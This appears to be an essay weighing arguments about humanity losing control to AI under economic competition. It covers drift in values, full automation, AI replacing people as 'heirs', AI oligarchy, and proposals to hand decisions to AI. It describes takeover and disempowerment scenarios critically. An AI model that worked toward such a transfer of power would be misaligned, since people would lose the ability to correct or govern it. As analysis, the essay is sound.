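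This is mostly right over thousands of years but too strong over decades. A worldwide vaccination campaign had wiped out smallpox by 1980, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is now recovering. Hanson's comparison with a world where nobody tried is also impossible to check, because we can't observe that world.

### Steering, stopping and being needed

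The disagreement is partly about what counts as control. A society can steer by choosing a large-scale goal and reaching it, as when countries eradicated smallpox. It can also stop something it dislikes without a plan for what should happen instead. And people have some influence merely because others need them to work, fight and raise children.

People have stopped changes more often than they have directed them. Hanson himself writes that fifty years ago the public imagined a nuclear-powered future and "basically voted no", and that it has since done much the same with the genetic engineering of humans. He fears that voters will stop AI too, then the next big change, until progress ends. People who could do that would have a great deal of power over the future, even if they could not say where it should go. Competition especially threatens this power, because it puts anyone who refuses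 alone at a great disadvantage.

Being needed is the oldest and most widely shared kind of influence, since even people with no vote or property have had it. It has often protected them badly, because a society that depends on human work has to keep enough people alive and working but doesn't have to treat them well. The early farmers in Dafoe's example were needed, yet Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that they were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. In the Caribbean sugar colonies, deaths among enslaved people exceeded births for most of the eighteenth century, and planters bought replacements from Africa.

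### How far history could drift

Even this weak constraint may have mattered a lot. Nobody steered history, but rulers, priests and markets all depended on people who feel hunger and pain and mostly love their children. Societies could still practice slavery and human sacrifice, but none could last if it gave up food or children altogether. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in the United States in the nineteenth century and now have a handful.

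AI would loosen the constraint, because an economy that ran on machines could continue without satisfying any human want. Garfinkel accepts part of this reply. He thinks human biology strongly favours certain values and that AI systems need not share them, so anyone who worries about future agents with very different, bad values has good reason to focus on AI. He objects only to calling this a loss of control. Whether the outcome will be worse, he says, is a separate question from whether people will have less freedom to choose it.

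Hanson sees much less difference between people and machines. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he argues that culture already makes human desires very flexible, and that the usual reasons for expecting AI to want strange things would also apply to any descendants shaped by selection. He also expects designers to make AI think roughly like people, so that it fits jobs designed for people (*What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Quillette, 2023).

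That last point is sensible while AI works among people. It is much weaker for companies run by AI that deal mainly with one another, since nothing would keep their jobs similar to human ones. Hanson's own *On Evolved Values* (2021) also predicts that, with enough further selection, people's descendants will consciously want more descendants. Friendship and laughter would last only as long as they helped with that. He applies this to biological descendants as well as artificial ones, so on his view AI mainly brings the same outcome sooner, and he does not see why the timing should matter.

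The speed of change matters to people who would be alive to see it. Forty human generations take about a thousand years. If AI systems designed their successors every six months, forty generations would take twenty years, and people would have much less time to notice where things were going and object. If human values would eventually drift just as far, that is a reason to worry about both kinds of drift. Hanson says a government strong enough to halt selection across all of civilisation could stop the drift, but he thinks such a civilisation might slowly rot and that stopping the drift this way is not worth it.

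### The case for full automation

Barnett and colleagues, who founded Mechanize, think people should hurry towards full automation even if they could delay it. They expect automation to bring cures that greatly extend billions of lives, to end chronic pain, and to let people control their own moods.

The founders' second essay, *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), argues that wages might fall below what a person needs to survive, but that most people would still become far richer because they would live on investments, property and government payments. Families once needed their children's labour. When machines made them richer, they sent the children to school, and the founders expect adults to stop working in much the same way. They also point out that rich countries have raised social spending from under 10 per cent of national income a century ago to between 15 and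 35 per cent today, despite the wishes of many wealthy people.

By their estimate, an economy ten times as large would let the United States lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. The arithmetic holds up, because paying about 270 million adults that much would cost some $40 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of that larger economy's annual output.

It is a separate question whether anyone would make the payments. Children gained from the end of child labour without ever running the household, because the adults who ran it loved them. If adults became dependent in the same way, someone else would have the parents' power over them. The founders also point to Qatar, where rich citizens rely on migrant workers. But those citizens are allied with the state that controls the migrants, and in a fully automated country AI would do both the migrants' work and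 the state's. The governments that increased social spending also needed their citizens' labour and taxes.

The founders' best argument is that if full automation would soon cure most diseases, a year's delay could lead to tens of millions of avoidable deaths, since around 60 million people die each year. Anyone who wants to slow AI down to preserve human control has to take those deaths into account. They are a strong reason to automate medical research, but a much weaker reason to automate government or remove people from every company. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that even if full automation is inevitable, many paths lead to it, and people are choosing between them now.

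### Machines as heirs

Some writers would accept AI that replaced people, so long as the AI had lives worth living. Hanson argues in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023) that AI systems are literally humanity's descendants, because most of what people inherit is now culture, and developers are passing on things like friendship, music, law and democracy to AI. He compares stopping AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stayed. In September 2026 he was still urging readers not to "other" AI, that is, not to treat it as a suspect outsider.

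Sutton takes a similar view. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that they might eventually become people's "successors".

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, goes further. It concludes that if people can create artificial creatures with better lives than their own, they should engineer their own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to those creatures. Shiller argues that people have a strong moral reason to give later generations a significantly better world if they can do so with a comparatively small sacrifice. He thinks they may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits they choose.

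Shiller's argument depends on someone choosing the creatures' traits. Under unchecked competition, a developer who chose traits that make for a good life would lose to one who chose traits for performance. A reader could therefore agree with Shiller completely and still oppose a succession that nobody designed.

It is hard to predict what competition would favor instead. Assadi suggests that it might give digital minds more joy in their work, or more fear of doing it badly. Either could raise output, so competition alone gives no reason to expect joy rather than fear. It might also produce the world Bostrom described, in which work and invention continue but nobody is conscious. Minds could lose consciousness if it did not help them compete, which Assadi compares to whales losing their feet. Hanson thinks joy is probably common among possible minds, but he gives little evidence. Nobody yet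 has a reliable test for whether an AI system feels anything, so people could hand the world to AI systems that enjoy none of it and never find out.

Moral philosophers would disagree about even a peaceful replacement of people by AI. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three positions on human extinction. On "equivalence" views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, so nothing would be wrong with people having fewer children and dying out in comfort. On "further-loss" views, what would be missing afterwards also matters, though successors who continued science and art might make up for some of that loss. On "pro-extinctionist" views, a world without people would be better.

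### Does it matter who decides?

Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines towards independence from the United States, said he preferred a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. He added that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own. This is a practical argument, since people who can replace their rulers can correct their rulers' mistakes. Many people find his preference attractive even without this argument, because they think self-government has value whatever its results, just as an adult whose guardian chose her job, home and husband would have lost something even if the guardian chose well.

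On this view, generous payments from an AI-run economy would not make up for the loss. Nor would it help if AI had won its position fairly. Hanson complains in Quillette that critics would object to AI at the centre of civilisation even if it had earned that place under the rules that now decide which people run things. But those rules mostly decide who gets customers and jobs, and winning every customer in a town does not give a company the right to govern it.

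Most individuals have very little say over the future now. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so taking away one person's vote would hardly change the course of events. The control that humans would lose is something they share, and some people will value that much less than health or money.

People have far more control over their own lives than over the distant future, and Garfinkel thinks the worry may be clearer when framed as losing control over their own lives. He writes that the people in *The Matrix*, whom machines keep in a simulated world, may have only slightly less control over the distant future than hunter-gatherers had, but much less over their own lives. By the same reasoning, a future in which AI ran the economy and people still ran their families and towns would preserve a good part of self-government, but only as long as the AI, or whoever commanded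 it, left them alone.

### Whose control?

"Human control" could also mean control by very few humans. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes a cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt gains power over the United States. He suggests that the yogurt, which most viewers would take for AI, could stand for the people who will command AI, and writes that "AI oligarchy and tyranny may not be much better than AI Armageddon".

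In Carvalho's scenario, governments under pressure from foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies absorb much of the economy and become part of the security state. Once machines do the work and the fighting, the elite has no reason to pay for public schools or a basic income, and might eventually see no reason for everyone else to exist. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely catastrophe.

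Although his argument blames competition, one of his main remedies is competition policy, because in his scenario rivalry between states creates monopolies at home. A government could therefore need both a treaty with other states and antitrust law at home. The two can conflict, because breaking up a leading AI company creates more competitors, and in some versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model that makes a race more dangerous.

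Rule by a human tyrant could be better or worse than rule by an indifferent AI. Tyrants need air and food, so they would at least keep the planet habitable, and most care about somebody. But they also have motives for cruelty, such as revenge, that an indifferent AI would lack. In the past, tyrants have died, and their deaths have sometimes allowed people to recover their freedom. But Assadi points out that medicine might one day let leaders stay in office indefinitely, and that AI could preserve a ruler's goals unchanged. The subjects of a worldwide tyranny would also have no freer neighbouring country to compare it with.

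Yet by Assadi's standard, humanity chooses its future if "some group of humans" decides, even once, what goals to give the AI. A vote of all adults would meet that standard, but so would a meeting of twelve executives. Someone who values human control because people should govern themselves has little reason to welcome the executives' meeting.

### Compared with what?

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing an AI-run future with different alternatives. If the likeliest alternative to unchecked competition is rule by a few people, the verdicts might look like this.

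| Result of unchecked competition | Compared with the present | Compared with an ideal of collective choice | Compared with rule by a few |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live well but decide little | Richer, with less say | A loss, unless people would have chosen it | Probably better for most people |
| People die out gently and AI has good lives | Depends on whether the lives of AI can replace those of people | A loss, unless people would have chosen it | Possibly better |
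| Machines produce a great deal and nobody is conscious | A disaster | A disaster | Worse, unless the rulers make most lives not worth living |

A voter in a rich democracy has much more influence to lose than someone living on three dollars a day under a dictator, and less to gain from abundance. People dying of a disease that AI might cure have reason to accept more risk than either of them.

Compared with an ideal in which people choose their future collectively, almost any unplanned future is a loss, but so is nearly all of history. The comparison makes most sense if people could come closer to that ideal. Garfinkel suggests that humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control of its future by coordinating, and could miss it for political reasons, as governments did in 1946 when they failed to agree on the Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons. Missing the opportunity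 would be bad only if the people who took it would have chosen a better future than the one that happened without it.

Assadi names three ways to escape competition: a world government, strong agreements between states, or defences so good that a society can ignore its rivals, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before ships reached them. If all three fail, he thinks it is hard to see how competition would not determine the future. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working, even if the others have failed, the chance that all three fail is one in eight. For that chance to be below one in a hundred, each would need about a 79 per cent chance of working.

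Comparing a proposal with what would most likely happen otherwise is the most useful comparison for making a decision, but also the easiest to abuse. An essay from the research organisation Forethought recommends handing important decisions to AI systems that reflect carefully on moral philosophy. The essay considers the objection that this would disenfranchise people, and replies that the world's current path would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. This is a good reply if the forecast is right. But a bleak enough forecast can justify almost any transfer of power, and forecasts about AI are often wrong. If this one proved wrong, people could take back power they had handed over on a trial basis, but not power they had given up permanently.
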